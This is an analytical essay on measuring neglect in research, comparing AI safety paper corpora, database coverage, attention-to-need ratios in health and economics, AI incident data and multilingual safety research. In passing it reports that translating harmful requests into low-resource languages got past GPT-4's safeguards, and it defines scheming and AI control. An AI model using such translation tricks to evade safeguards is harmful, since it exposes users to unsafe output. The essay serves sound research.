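The two teams largely agree on what an ethics paper is, but Silva and Oduro gave the safety label to only 27.3% of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers, or about 514 of 1,882. The true overlap may be smaller, because these labels come from the first stage, and the second stage removed about three in ten of the papers labelled as safety.

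Part of the disagreement comes from how safety is defined. Roytburg and Miller follow a broad agenda that counts robustness, estimates of uncertainty and formal verification as safety. Silva and Oduro put most such work under reliability, and suggest that readers who prefer the broad definition add the reliability class to the safety class. This raises agreement from 27.3% to 58.3%, which removes less than half of the gap.

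Most of the rest is the 32.1% of papers that Silva and Oduro's model put under general machine learning. They explain that these papers use safety vocabulary in another sense. In "conservative" reinforcement learning, for instance, a system that learns by trial and error makes pessimistic estimates of actions it has not tried, which may have nothing to do with protecting anyone.

Roytburg and Miller knew that their keywords let in irrelevant papers. In a test on 225 papers, the safety keywords found 90.7% of the safety papers but had a false-positive rate of 41.3%. The 90.7% is probably too high, because the safety papers in the test came from the same surveys that had supplied the keywords. To remove the irrelevant papers, they had a language model reread every paper the keywords caught, which cut the total from 11,831 to 6,442. Two people who checked 120 of the model's decisions agreed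 with 91% and 94% of them, which makes it hard to dismiss a third of the safety papers as mistakes. Silva and Oduro do not report that anyone read the 600 or so papers in question, so it is unclear which model classified them correctly.

Agreement also depended on where a paper appeared. It was above 95% at two of the ethics conferences but 37.3% at NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference in the comparison. A topic that has its own conferences is easier to count consistently than one spread through a much larger literature.

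The comparison starts from Roytburg and Miller's papers, so it shows little about which papers they missed. Silva and Oduro's first stage classified 3,172 papers as safety, but only about 680 of those are among the 4,317 matched papers. Some of the others must come from conferences or years that only one team covered, but the keywords probably missed some too.

ETO's definition settles some neglect claims in advance, as Silva and Oduro's partly does for race. It excludes research on indirect effects, and ETO gives the example of an article on how large-scale use of AI might eventually destabilise some kinds of government. A critic who searched ETO's data for work on political instability would therefore find little, however much AI safety researchers had written about it. ETO's rules also ordinarily exclude research agendas, so they may exclude *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Roytburg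 and Miller credit with defining a technical agenda for the field.

### What the databases leave out

Strauss and colleagues took most of their papers from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work, which they searched by institution. They report that it contained no papers from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, although an appendix says only that papers from Anthropic and OpenAI "can sometimes be sparse". They filled the gap with research from the two companies' websites. This raised Anthropic's count from zero to 62 papers, with credit for each paper divided among its authors' institutions.

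Their dataset still has gaps. It includes one of OpenAI's most influential papers only in an early version without citation data. The full paper had about 13,000 citations and the rest of OpenAI's work in the dataset had 17,709, so this gap removes about 42% of the company's citations. That makes almost no difference to a count of papers, but it matters a good deal for a claim about whose research other people use.

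Counts of papers are also biased toward organisations that publish a lot. The ten companies with the most articles on ETO's list include Robert Bosch, a German engineering group with 93 articles, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Those two may publish too few articles to qualify. But in Strauss and colleagues' data, each had more citations for its safety research than any of the six universities.

Databases also differ in the languages they cover. Céspedes, Kozlowski and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex*, compared papers published from 2000 to 2020. According to each database's own labels, more than 96% of the papers in Web of Science were in English, compared with 75% in OpenAlex. Most of OpenAlex's non-English papers seem to be missing from Web of Science. *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies* (2025) covers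 only records found in both databases, and about 99% of those are in English.

OpenAlex's language labels are often wrong. Fourteen people checked the language of 5,747 papers for Céspedes and colleagues, who estimate that 14.7% of the database's papers have the wrong label. Around 5.5 million Chinese papers and 4 million Russian papers are listed as English. The software that assigns the labels reads only the abstract, or the title if there is no abstract, and these can be in English when the paper is not. Filtering for English will therefore keep many papers written in other languages, and counting Chinese papers by their label will miss millions.

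To measure coverage by country, Maddi, Maisonobe and Boukacem-Zeghmouri (2024), in *Geographical and Disciplinary Coverage of Open Access Journals*, checked which of the 62,701 open-access (free-to-read) publications in an international directory each database included. *The open access coverage of OpenAlex, Scopus and Web of Science* (2024) reports similar figures from an earlier survey of journals that run on Open Journal Systems, a widely used publishing program. Most of those journals are in middle-income countries, and fewer than 1% are in low-income ones.

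| Share included in the database | Web of Science | Scopus | OpenAlex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-access publications in the international directory | 10% | 12% | 55% |
| Journals that run on Open Journal Systems | 1.2% | 5.7% | 63.8% |

Maddi and colleagues also calculated a coverage index for each region:

coverage index = (share of the region's journals in the database) / (share of all journals in the database)

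An index of 1 means the database covers the region as well as it covers the rest of the world. Oceania scored 4.30 in Web of Science, 3.39 in Scopus and 1.46 in OpenAlex. Web of Science and Scopus over-represent high-income countries. OpenAlex is more balanced overall, but it under-represents Africa as much as Web of Science does.

OpenAlex is still the better database for finding a particular African paper, because it includes far more journals from everywhere. If a region's index were 0.5 in both databases, Web of Science would include about 5% of the region's journals and OpenAlex about 27%. But either database would distort a comparison of Africa's output with Europe's.

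China is particularly hard to assess. *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (2025) lists China, Indonesia and Russia as the countries whose coverage differs most between OpenAlex and Web of Science. ETO finds that Chinese organisations are less prominent in AI safety than in AI research as a whole. But according to ETO's *Documentation*, Chinese policies have made Chinese-language publications difficult to obtain, and ETO's counts leave out any article without an English title or abstract. The finding could reflect what Chinese researchers study, or which of their papers they publish in English.

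None of these coverage figures is specific to AI, where researchers publish much of their work at English-language conferences. The gaps probably have little effect on a count of what people in the hubs have written. They matter more when comparing the hubs with everyone else. A warning in an Indonesian or Nigerian journal is much more likely to be missing than one from Stanford, so the comparison understates how much people outside the hubs said.

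### Preprints, reports and forums

Leaving out grey literature has the opposite effect because it excludes much of what people in the hubs write. Roytburg and Miller exclude preprints because they haven't been peer reviewed, because many later appear as conference papers and would be counted twice, and because finding the relevant ones would in practice require following links between authors, which would bias a study of those links.

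These are good reasons in a study of who works with whom, but most of them matter less in a study of neglect. An unreviewed preprint still shows what its authors were working on. Double counting is also manageable, since Strauss and colleagues included preprints and merged records with the same title. They also counted research posts from company websites, so theirs is the only one of the four corpora that includes much company writing of this kind.

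None of the four covers the forums. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh write that a truly comprehensive analysis would need to examine what people post there, and *How much of ML research is about AI safety* lists forum posts as possible future work. A corpus of forum posts is harder to build than a corpus of papers. A post can be a two-paragraph question or a report longer than most conference papers, and a comment may contain a more important idea than the post itself. Authors also often post summaries of their own papers. No committee decides what gets in, so there is no obvious total to use in calculating a share.

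Counting forum posts together with papers would make a topic that people like to argue about seem to receive more research than one that takes a year of experiments. Separate counts for conference papers, preprints, company reports and forum posts would be more informative. A topic missing from all four would be a much stronger case of neglect than one missing only from conference papers.

### Testing a corpus with a known topic

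Someone searching a literature can include a positive control, a topic the field is known to have worked on, just as a chemist testing water for lead also tests a sample known to contain it. If the search fails to find that topic, its failure to find another one is weak evidence of neglect. Anthropic's papers were an accidental control for Strauss and colleagues. The company is known to publish research, so a count of zero papers was evidence of a fault in the source.

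Silva and Oduro's data provide a control for AI safety topics, because their model assigned each of the 2,182 safety papers a main subject. Four of the subjects concern dangers that many people in the field take very seriously:

- Control is about preventing an AI system from doing damage even if it is working against the people who run it.
- Scheming is when a system deceives people in order to pursue aims of its own.
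- Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could, for example, help someone carry out a cyberattack.
- Biorisk is the danger that AI will help someone make a biological weapon.

Only 28 papers were mainly about one of these four subjects, which are also rare in the data behind *How much of ML research is about AI safety*.

| Main subject | Silva and Oduro | *How much of ML research is about AI safety* |
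|---|---|---|
| Control | 2 | 9 |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 34 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 55 |
| Biorisk | 1 | 3 |
| All four | 28 of 2,182 (1.3%) | 101 of 2,328 (4.3%) |

The higher share in the LessWrong post may have to do with timing. About 43% of its safety papers are from 2026, a year that Silva and Oduro left out, and the post notes that scheming and dangerous-capability evaluations have grown from almost nothing. The two results are not fully independent, since both teams used DeepSeek models and very similar lists of subjects.

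AI safety researchers do work on these four subjects. Silva and Oduro describe how the safety policies of leading AI companies centre on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and require a company to act when a model crosses a threshold. A company can't apply such a threshold without testing for the capability. Silva and Oduro also cite *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), a preprint by Google DeepMind researchers, but their corpus contains no preprints.

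It also leaves out workshop papers, company reports, and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where we would expect many evaluations to appear. The counting method lowers the numbers further. The model gave each paper only one main subject, so it could have filed a paper that uses interpretability to detect scheming under interpretability rather than scheming.

Silva and Oduro instead conclude from the 28 papers that the catastrophic risks the field publicly cites to justify its work are almost absent from its peer-reviewed research. That is a fair description of these ten conferences. But if the conferences represented the whole field, we would also have to conclude that AI safety researchers neglect biorisk.

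If the field has produced N pieces of work on a topic, and each has probability c of reaching the corpus and being counted, the earlier formula gives a (1 − c)^N chance of finding none. Nobody seems to have counted all the work on control, but suppose there were 100 pieces and only the two control papers showed up. Then c would be about 2%. Another topic with 50 pieces of work and the same c would have a 36% chance of a zero count, so a topic with a substantial literature could be missing from the conferences. By the 3/n rule, a zero count would rule out only totals above about 150.

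The value of c also differs between topics. Companies and non-profits do much of the work on control and dangerous capabilities, and they can publish it as reports. University researchers have more reason to submit to conferences. A count of zero would therefore be stronger evidence that the field overlooked a topic if that topic mainly interests academics. The best comparison is a topic whose researchers are similar and publish in similar places.

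A poor result on the control also doesn't show that the missing work exists somewhere else; someone has to look for it. Silva and Oduro looked beyond the conferences, at company safety policies, and found some coverage of discrimination, but not much. They report that most of the policies have no trigger for discriminatory or racial harm. The two exceptions they name are NVIDIA's policy, which covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

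The 28 papers are also an imperfect control for Silva and Oduro's best-known zero, the absence of safety papers that name Black communities. Their model could recognise papers that name Black communities, since it found 77 among those on ethics. A single mention in the abstract was enough for that count, whereas a paper counted towards biorisk only if biorisk was its main subject. Because the test for race was much easier to pass, the zero is more striking than the single biorisk paper next to it. A fairer control would be to have the model check whether each of the 2,182 abstracts mentions biological weapons at all. If only two or three did, the corpus would be a poor place to look for either topic, but if 200 did, it would be much harder to attribute the zero to the corpus.

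## Comparing attention with need

We can judge whether a topic got less attention than it warranted only by comparing the number of papers on it with an outside measure of need. People who study health research, genetics and economics have made such comparisons for years, and the difficulties they met also arise in studies of AI.

### The attention ratio

The simplest comparison divides one share by another:

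attention ratio = (topic's share of the field's papers) / (topic's share of total need)

If a topic accounts for 5% of a field's papers and 10% of the harm the field is trying to prevent, its ratio is 0.5. A ratio below 1 means the topic's share of papers is smaller than its share of the need.

In practice, some topics will always have a ratio below 1. The topics' shares of papers and shares of need each add up to 100%, so if one topic's ratio is above 1, another's must be below 1. A critic who searches a long list of ratios will therefore nearly always find something to call neglected. The ratio also stays the same if the whole field doubles in size, so a ratio of 1 does not show that a topic gets enough research.

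### Disease and health research

Health researchers have the best-developed measure of need. The World Health Organization estimates the burden of each disease in disability-adjusted life years, which combine the years people lose by dying early with the years they live in poor health. *Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts* (Yegros-Yegros, van de Klippe et al., 2020) compared the burden of 134 diseases in 2010 with the papers published on them from 2010 to 2014.

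Diseases that weigh more heavily on rich countries, such as breast cancer and Alzheimer's disease, caused 13% of the world's disease burden and received 34% of the papers, a ratio of 2.6. Diseases found almost only in poorer countries, such as malaria, caused 14% of the burden and received 4% of the papers, a ratio of 0.29. Diseases of rich countries therefore received about ten times as much research relative to their burden. This gap is large, but smaller than the one implied by an often-repeated claim from the 1990s that diseases causing 90% of the world's health problems received only 10% of research money. That would mean ratios of 0.11 for those diseases and 9 for all others.

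The result depends on whose need one measures. Rich countries publish close to 80% of the papers but bear 10% of the disease burden. They devote 3% of their papers to diseases found almost only in poorer countries. That share is far too small given the world's disease burden, but about twice what their own burden would predict. Those papers still make up 58% of all research on these diseases, because low-income countries publish so few papers of any kind.

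A topic can therefore have a low ratio even if nobody is ignoring it, because most researchers live where the problem is rare. *Attention to Local Health Burden and the Global Disparity of Health Research* (2014) concludes that attention to local disease is probably a primary cause of the inequality. It is not the only cause, since researchers in lower-middle-income countries, a group dominated by India, gave the diseases of rich countries about three times the attention that local burden would predict. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues tentatively suggest that citations may be part of the reason, since researchers in middle-income countries are cited more for work on those diseases.

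They also warn against expecting every ratio to be 1. Doctors already know how to treat many complications of childbirth, for example, but women die because the treatment does not reach them. More biomedical research would do little to prevent these deaths, so a low ratio may be reasonable.

Ratios can also improve without any change in what researchers do. Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025), in *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden*, linked 8.6 million papers to the burden of 16 groups of diseases. Their measure of the overall mismatch, which is zero when every ratio is 1, fell by about half between 1999 and 2019. The fall was almost the same when they held each disease's share of papers at its 1999 level, but it disappeared when they held the burden constant instead. Researchers had hardly changed what they worked on, but the burden of infectious disease had shrunk.

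The Covid-19 pandemic showed that researchers can respond quickly. In 2019, respiratory infections and tuberculosis accounted for 8% of the burden and 3% of the papers, a paper-to-burden ratio of about 0.4. Over the next two years, their share of the burden rose to 13–16% and their share of papers to 12–14%, which brought the ratio close to 1.

### Genes that nobody studies

Geneticists cannot directly measure how much research a gene deserves, so they look for signs that it matters. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) used two signs. One is that people rarely carry mutations that disable the gene, which suggests that the body cannot do without it. The other is that large genetic surveys have linked the gene to a disease or other trait.

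The most-studied genes were about three to five times as likely to show these signs of importance. The difference in attention was much larger, and Stoeger and colleagues estimated it at 13-fold. Researchers do favour important genes, but they concentrate on a few of them far more than the signs of importance justify. Of all genes, 27% had never been studied in a full publication, although data that could guide an experiment already existed for 83% of those genes.

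Much of the imbalance reflects which genes were studied early. The 16% of genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 still accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. Stoeger and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict how much the US National Institutes of Health spent on each gene. Predictions based on a gene's physical and biological features and earlier work on its counterparts in other species had a rank correlation of 0.70 with actual spending (1 would mean identical rankings). Predictions based only on known links to disease had a correlation of 0.43, and adding those links to the other information raised its correlation only from 0.70 to 0.73.

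*Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024) looks for the stage at which researchers drop less familiar genes. It examines 148 studies that measured the activity of thousands of genes at once. Together, the studies found changes in 18,295 genes, but their titles and abstracts named only 161, most of them already well studied. The researchers who ran these studies had data on the unfamiliar genes but left them out when they summarised their results. A count based on titles and abstracts would miss their work on those genes.

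The 18,295 genes include nearly every human gene that codes for a protein, so being on that list is little evidence of a gene's importance. A shorter list is a better guide. Richardson and colleagues cite earlier work on the genes that a US government programme had identified as promising targets for Alzheimer's drugs. Of those genes, 44% had never appeared in the title or abstract of a paper on the disease.

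### Race in economics

When a subject has no agreed measure of need, one field's attention to it can be compared with that of other fields. Advani, Ash and colleagues (2021) did this for economics in *Race-related research in economics and other social sciences*. They searched almost half a million papers published between 1960 and 2020 and counted a paper as race-related if its title named a racial or ethnic group, or if its title or abstract mentioned both a group and an issue such as discrimination.

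| Field | Papers searched | Race-related papers | Share in recent years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 224,855 | 3,000 | just under 2% |
| Political science | 110,835 | 4,000 | about 4% |
| Sociology | 138,188 | 13,000 | over 12% |

The search method probably doesn't explain the difference. Advani and colleagues chose issue keywords that suited economics, so they probably missed more papers in the other two fields. Their search would also miss theoretical economics papers that describe discrimination between abstract "blue" and "red" groups, but these would have to make up the vast majority of economists' work on race to account for the difference.

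The difference is harder to interpret. Political scientists are a good benchmark for economists only if they give race about the right amount of attention and the two fields have similar responsibilities. Otherwise, economists may be doing too little, sociologists may be doing too much, or both may be doing what suits their subject. In a later study, *Race-related Research in Economics*, Advani, Ash and colleagues (2025) decline to take a "normative stance" and offer their counts as information for people who want to argue about how much is enough.

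The later study searched nearly the same economics papers with refined keywords and found just over 4,000 on race, a third more than before but still less than 2% of the total. It also compared branches of economics with one another, which partly avoids the problem that disciplines have different purposes. In a leading American series of working papers, race features in at least 7% of papers on labour economics, urban economics and economic history, and least often in papers on macroeconomics. Even among papers about inequality or diversity, those on race are concentrated in a few branches.

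In the 2021 study, Advani and colleagues asked 240 academic and government economists to estimate the share of papers on race in each field. About 90% guessed too high for economics, and the median guess was roughly four times the measured share. People who work in a field may overestimate how much their colleagues publish on a topic, and so sincerely deny that the field neglects it.

### AI incidents and the risks that experts name

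The most obvious yardstick for AI safety research is the harm that AI systems have already caused. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, took 869 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and harms compiled from 4,406 media reports. They compared these with two sets of risks that experts had named:

- The researchers' risks were 967 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects them from 43 published frameworks.
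- The developers' risks were 37,401 mentions in model cards, the documents that developers post alongside their models on the sharing site Hugging Face.

Rao and colleagues sorted all three sets into the same seven categories. The table combines the two largest because the paper's text doesn't give researchers' figures for each one separately. The researchers' 40% is 100% minus the shares of the other five categories.

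| Type of harm | Incidents | Researchers' risks | Ratio | Developers' risks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, toxicity and system failures | 51% | about 40% | 0.78 | 81% | 1.6 |
| Malicious use | 22% | 17% | 0.77 | 4% | 0.18 |
| Misinformation | 13% | 6% | 0.46 | 10% | 0.77 |
| Privacy and security | 8% | 12% | 1.5 | 3% | 0.38 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 4% | 18% | 4.5 | under 2% | under 0.5 |
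| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 2% | 7% | 3.5 | 0.6% | 0.3 |

Rao and colleagues conclude that both researchers and developers have blind spots for malicious use and misinformation. For researchers, the evidence is much stronger for misinformation than for malicious use. Their ratio for malicious use is 0.77, almost the same as for discrimination, toxicity and system failures, and hardly anyone would say AI researchers overlook those topics. For developers, malicious use does stand out, but most of their data is copied text. Of the model cards with a section on risk, 96% had a section identical to another card's, and Rao and colleagues kept these duplicates in the comparison.

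The researchers' figures are shares of entries in the repository, not shares of papers. A framework is a list of risks, and a risk usually appears in it once or twice whether many teams are studying it or none. Rao and colleagues note a growing body of research on misinformation. A topic could have a low share of the entries and a high share of the papers, so these ratios are at best a rough guide to what researchers work on.

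Another problem is that people sorted the researchers' risks by hand, while a language model sorted the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tested the model on the researchers' risks, it agreed with the human labels 83% of the time. In many of the disagreements, the model put a risk under malicious use (32) or misinformation (26) when people had put it elsewhere. If it sorted incidents the same way, it would have inflated both categories among the incidents but not among the researchers' risks. Misinformation accounts for about 58 of the researchers' 967 risks, and adding the 26 would raise its share to 8.7% and its ratio from 0.46 to 0.67. The same correction would raise the ratio for malicious use to 0.92. These are upper limits, since the model presumably also moved some risks out of these categories.

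Counting incidents also treats them all as equally serious. A warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray and injured workers counts the same as an image search for "CEO" whose first female result was a Barbie doll. Disease burden is a better measure partly because it gives more weight to a death than to a mild illness.

### Harms that leave no incident

The more basic objection is that journalists choose what to report and may overlook the same harms as researchers, which would hide neglect. If a harm deserved 10% of the attention but made up only 1% of both the incidents and the researchers' risks, its ratio would be 1 and it would not look neglected. Overlooking the same harms would not explain a ratio below 1. But a low ratio for misinformation could be misleading if journalists report it too much, which is plausible because a faked video of a politician makes a good story.

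News outlets have little to report about slow harms and nothing to report about harms that have not happened yet. Rao and colleagues use this point to defend researchers, describing the attention to socioeconomic harm, with its ratio of 4.5, as "forward-looking" because such harms take longer to appear and are harder to trace to a cause. They make a similar argument about overreliance.

That reply is reasonable, but it weakens their finding about malicious use. If the database records too few slow harms, the shares of all the other harms are too high. Suppose researchers are right that socioeconomic harm and overreliance deserve 25% of the attention, rather than their 6% share of incidents. The combined share of all other harms would then fall from 94% to 75%. Misinformation would fall from 13% to 10.4%, giving a ratio of 0.58, and malicious use from 22% to 17.6%, giving a ratio of 0.97.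 Researchers would still appear to give misinformation less than its share, but the gap for malicious use would almost disappear, even without correcting the labels.

Incident counts can't measure the need for research on dangers that nobody has yet experienced. A harm with no incidents has a 0% share of need, so calculating its ratio of attention to need would require dividing by zero. Silva and Oduro found that the catastrophic risks the field cites in public are almost absent from its conference papers, but incident counts can't show whether that is too little attention. Researchers can instead estimate need as the probability of a disaster multiplied by its size, but experts disagree widely about both. Waiting until after a disaster to judge introduces hindsight bias.

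The number of incidents also depends on who counts them. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, extracted 1,130 incidents up to December 2024 from the same database in which Rao and colleagues counted 869 a month later. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) collects 1,331 publicly reported incidents, all involving children. A group that sets out to document one kind of harm can make it look far more common relative to the others.

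Newer incidents may also differ from older ones. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites annual totals from Stanford's AI Index: 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. It calls such figures severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and the law requires them to report only serious ones.

Piao and colleagues did look at research papers, comparing incidents with articles on AI security and with the policies under which 264 AI companies accept reports of security flaws. Academics and companies concentrated on technical weaknesses, such as ways to steal a model, while most incidents concerned harmful or false content. This seems to support Rao and colleagues, though not fully independently, because both teams used the same incident database. The academic articles also came from research on attacks, including papers at four security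 conferences. Technical weaknesses are likely to dominate such research, and researchers who study harmful content mostly publish elsewhere.

### Languages in safety research

Claims that neglect is getting worse raise another difficulty, because attention can grow by one measure while shrinking by another. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, report a "significant and growing language gap" in research on the safety of language models. They searched the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) for abstracts containing "safe" or "safety", read the nearly 300 papers they found, and discarded the 28% that were about something else. They recorded which languages each remaining paper studied.

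| Year | English only | Other or several languages | Difference | Share not limited to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 14% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 27% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 9 | 15% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 18 | 24% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 83 | 23% |

The gap between English-only papers and the others grew from 5 papers to 83. But English-only papers increased about 20-fold while the others increased 35-fold, so the others' share rose from 14% to 23%. Yong and colleagues write that the increase is "disproportionately concentrated in English-only research", but English-only papers made up 77% of the increase, less than their 86% share in 2020.

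An absolute gap mostly measures how fast a field is growing. If a field publishes N papers and a share s of them are not limited to English, the gap between English-only papers and the rest is N × (1 − 2s). If s stays constant and below half, the gap grows in proportion to N. The total here rose from 7 papers to 153. The gap would have reached 109 papers if the share had stayed at its 2020 level, but the share rose, which kept the gap smaller.

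The rise in the share is not solid evidence of progress either. The first year, 2020, had only seven papers, and one more on another language would have raised its share to 25%, higher than in 2024. The pooled share was 19% for 2020 to 2022 and 23% for 2023 and 2024, so the safest reading is that the share stayed low and changed little.

"A growing gap" ought to mean that the attention ratio is falling. Showing this requires knowing what share of the need concerns languages other than English, which Yong and colleagues do not estimate. If that share had stayed at half, the ratio would have risen from 0.29 to 0.46. If use of language models had spread quickly among speakers of other languages, the ratio could have fallen even as the share of papers rose.

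Someone who uses a chatbot in Bengali needs it to be safe in Bengali, however many papers there are on English. Yong and colleagues reproduce harmlessness scores for four early chatbots. One of them, Vicuna, scored 94.0 in English and 18.4 in Bengali. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which translating harmful requests into languages with little training data got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for widely used languages. These figures describe old models, but they show that the need was real. Repeating such tests on each new generation of models would show whether the gap in protection is growing, which counts of papers cannot show.

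The 23% is also too high a measure of the attention any one language receives, because it includes papers that cover many languages at once, often including English. Chinese, the second most studied language, appears about a tenth as often as English. Afrikaans appears in only one paper, which covers about 30 languages.

The search terms may have the opposite effect. Yong and colleagues checked the precision of their search but not its recall. A researcher who builds a detector for hate speech in Arabic may never call it safety work, and the search would then miss the paper. This would also happen with research on English, so it would distort the share only if it happened more often with other languages. If the search found papers on other languages half as often as papers on English, the true share for 2024 would be 37%:

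(35 × 2) / (35 × 2 + 118) = 37%

Nobody has shown that the difference is that large. The choice of conferences probably raised the 23% figure rather than lowered it, since Yong and colleagues picked the ACL believing that its papers covered more languages than those at the big machine-learning conferences. The share across all safety research could well be lower.

Lemofouet and colleagues used a broader search, with terms such as "toxicity" and "jailbreak" and the names of languages such as Hausa and Swahili. The search returned about 1,500 records, and they kept 50. They left out work purely on English, so their review cannot provide a new figure for English's share of the research. When they mention a growing gap, they are citing Yong and colleagues. Nearly all the methods they describe for making models safer in these languages date from 2025 or 2026, after Yong and colleagues' data end.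 To find out what Yong and colleagues' search missed, someone could read a random sample of ACL abstracts on hate speech, toxicity and misinformation, and compare how often those on English and those on other languages contain the word "safe" or "safety".

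## Tracing who raised a topic first

Critics of a field often say that outsiders raised a topic before its members did. To test this claim, an investigator has to establish priority by finding out who first stated the point in a reliably dated text. Counting papers cannot settle it, because a count doesn't show who came first.

One person may be the first to state an idea, another the first to demonstrate it with a proof or an experiment, and a third the first to influence what other people do. If an outsider wrote a sentence about a danger in 2015 and a member of the field measured it in 2020, a critic could correctly say that an outsider saw the danger first, and a member of the field could correctly reply that the field did the first real work on it.

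### The steps of a trace

A trace of priority has five steps:

1. Fix the exact statement.
2. List the names people gave the idea before its current name caught on.
3. Search backwards through the references of later texts, and search in other languages.
4. Date each text by its first public version, which may be a talk or a preprint.
5. Check who cited whom, to see whether one group learned of the idea from the other.

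Skipping a step usually hurts the outsider's case more than the insider's, because outsiders are more likely to use unfamiliar terms, write in other languages and publish in journals missing from the main databases.

### Levin and exhaustive search

Around 1971, researchers in North America and the Soviet Union independently discovered NP-completeness, a central idea in computer science. It concerns problems whose solutions are easy to check but seem hard to find. For example, if someone colours the points of a network with three colours, a computer can quickly check that no two linked points match, but finding such a colouring may require trying an enormous number of combinations. A problem of this kind is NP-complete if one can translate every other such problem into it, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them.

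Stephen Cook published the idea of NP-completeness in 1971, and in 1972 Richard Karp showed that many well-known problems are NP-complete. Leonid Levin, who had been working in Moscow under the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, was the third to publish, with similar results in *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973).

Earlier versions make the order less clear. The earliest documented date for Levin's results is 7 June 1972, when the journal received his paper. Trakhtenbrot's *A Survey of Russian Approaches to Perebor (Brute-Force Search) Algorithms* (1984) reports that Levin had already presented the results at seminars in Moscow and Leningrad in 1971. Trakhtenbrot wrote the survey partly because people in the West were unsure what Levin had done and when, but he gives no month for the seminars, so his account does not establish whether they came before or after Cook's paper. The account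 also seems to be second-hand on this point, since Trakhtenbrot worked on related problems in Novosibirsk, where he says people learned of the results only when Levin visited in April 1972.

Levin probably had not read Cook's paper, although it came out before he submitted his own. Trakhtenbrot writes that the American work reached the Soviet Union no earlier than 1973, and that the audience at a specialist conference in March of that year still had not heard of it. Levin's paper also cites earlier Soviet research on the subject, which suggests that he reached the idea by a different route.

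Who came first also depends on the exact statement. Soviet mathematicians had been arguing about exhaustive search since the 1950s. Sergey Yablonski conjectured in 1953–54 that some problems could not be solved without it, and in 1959 he claimed a proof. Levin writes in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* that Kolmogorov considered the claim baseless because the proof covered only one type of algorithm. Still, Yablonski said long before Cook that some problems seem to require exhaustive search. Cook and Levin are the candidates for showing that all such problems can be reduced to a single one. Karp was the first to show in print that many important practical problems can serve as that one, though Levin's paper gave six examples, some of which were also on Karp's list.

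The Soviet work is easy to miss because its terms were different. The Russian word for this kind of search is *perebor*, which translators have rendered as "exhaustive search", "sequential searching", "successive trials" and "thorough searching". Levin used "universal" for the problems that English speakers came to call "complete". Someone searching Soviet journals for a translation of "NP-complete" would not find his paper.

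A proof can contain a result that nobody states explicitly until later. In 1969 Trakhtenbrot's student Michael Dekhtiar published a proof about programs that can consult an imaginary source of instant answers. Trakhtenbrot points out that it contains a result that three American researchers, Baker, Gill and Solovay, first stated explicitly in 1975. The result is that, with a suitable source, some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. The Americans wanted to know whether standard methods could ever prove or disprove that such problems exist for ordinary programs. Trakhtenbrot says that he and Dekhtiar had no such purpose. It would be fair to credit Dekhtiar with the earlier proof, but misleading to say that he had already raised the Americans' question.

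Influence followed a different course again. Levin recalls that Kolmogorov urged him to publish, but he held back and spent years trying to connect his result to problems that mathematicians cared about. He finally submitted it, with several other papers, after he got into trouble with the communist authorities and friends warned him that he might soon be unable to publish. He credits Cook, Karp, and Garey and Johnson, who later wrote a textbook, with the "really revolutionary discovery" that a great many important problems in combinatorics are connected in this way. Combinatorics was popular in the West but not in Russia. Trakhtenbrot agrees that Levin's results caused less of a sensation than Karp's did in the United States, although Soviet specialists appreciated them.

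Levin's paper contained a second theorem, about the best possible way to search for a solution. The theorem attracted little attention, partly because the paper did not describe the method. Levin's colleagues in Novosibirsk never learned the method, and one of them, Sazonov, published his own in 1980. Even people who know that someone has stated a result may have to work it out again.

### Finding early texts through references

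A keyword search finds few early texts because they predate the current keywords. Later researchers may have cited those texts, though, so reference lists can lead back to them.

*Detecting the historical roots of research fields by reference publication year spectroscopy* (Marx, Bornmann and colleagues, 2013) collects the papers on a subject, extracts all their references, and counts the references by the year in which the cited work appeared. Most references are to recent work. Further back, a year with one influential publication shows up as a peak. To make the peaks clearer, the paper compares each year's count with the median for the five years centered on it. If a field's papers contain 4, 6, 50, 5 and 7 references to works from 1937 to 1941, the median is 6, and the count for 1939 is 44 above it. The investigator then looks up which works from 1939 the papers cite.

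Marx and colleagues tried this on 23,443 papers about graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick that researchers first isolated in 2004. The four clearest peaks came from works published in 1859–60, 1898, 1947 and 1958. A historical review of graphene research by specialists cited the same works. The older ones are about graphite or graphite oxide and do not mention graphene, so a search for "graphene" would have missed them.

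The review also cited two publications from 1840, which Marx and colleagues regard as precursors of the 1859–60 work. These produced only weak peaks. One appeared in a German journal, where Marx and colleagues would expect fewer citations. The method therefore worked well for finding early texts that the field still cites often, but it nearly missed the two from 1840.

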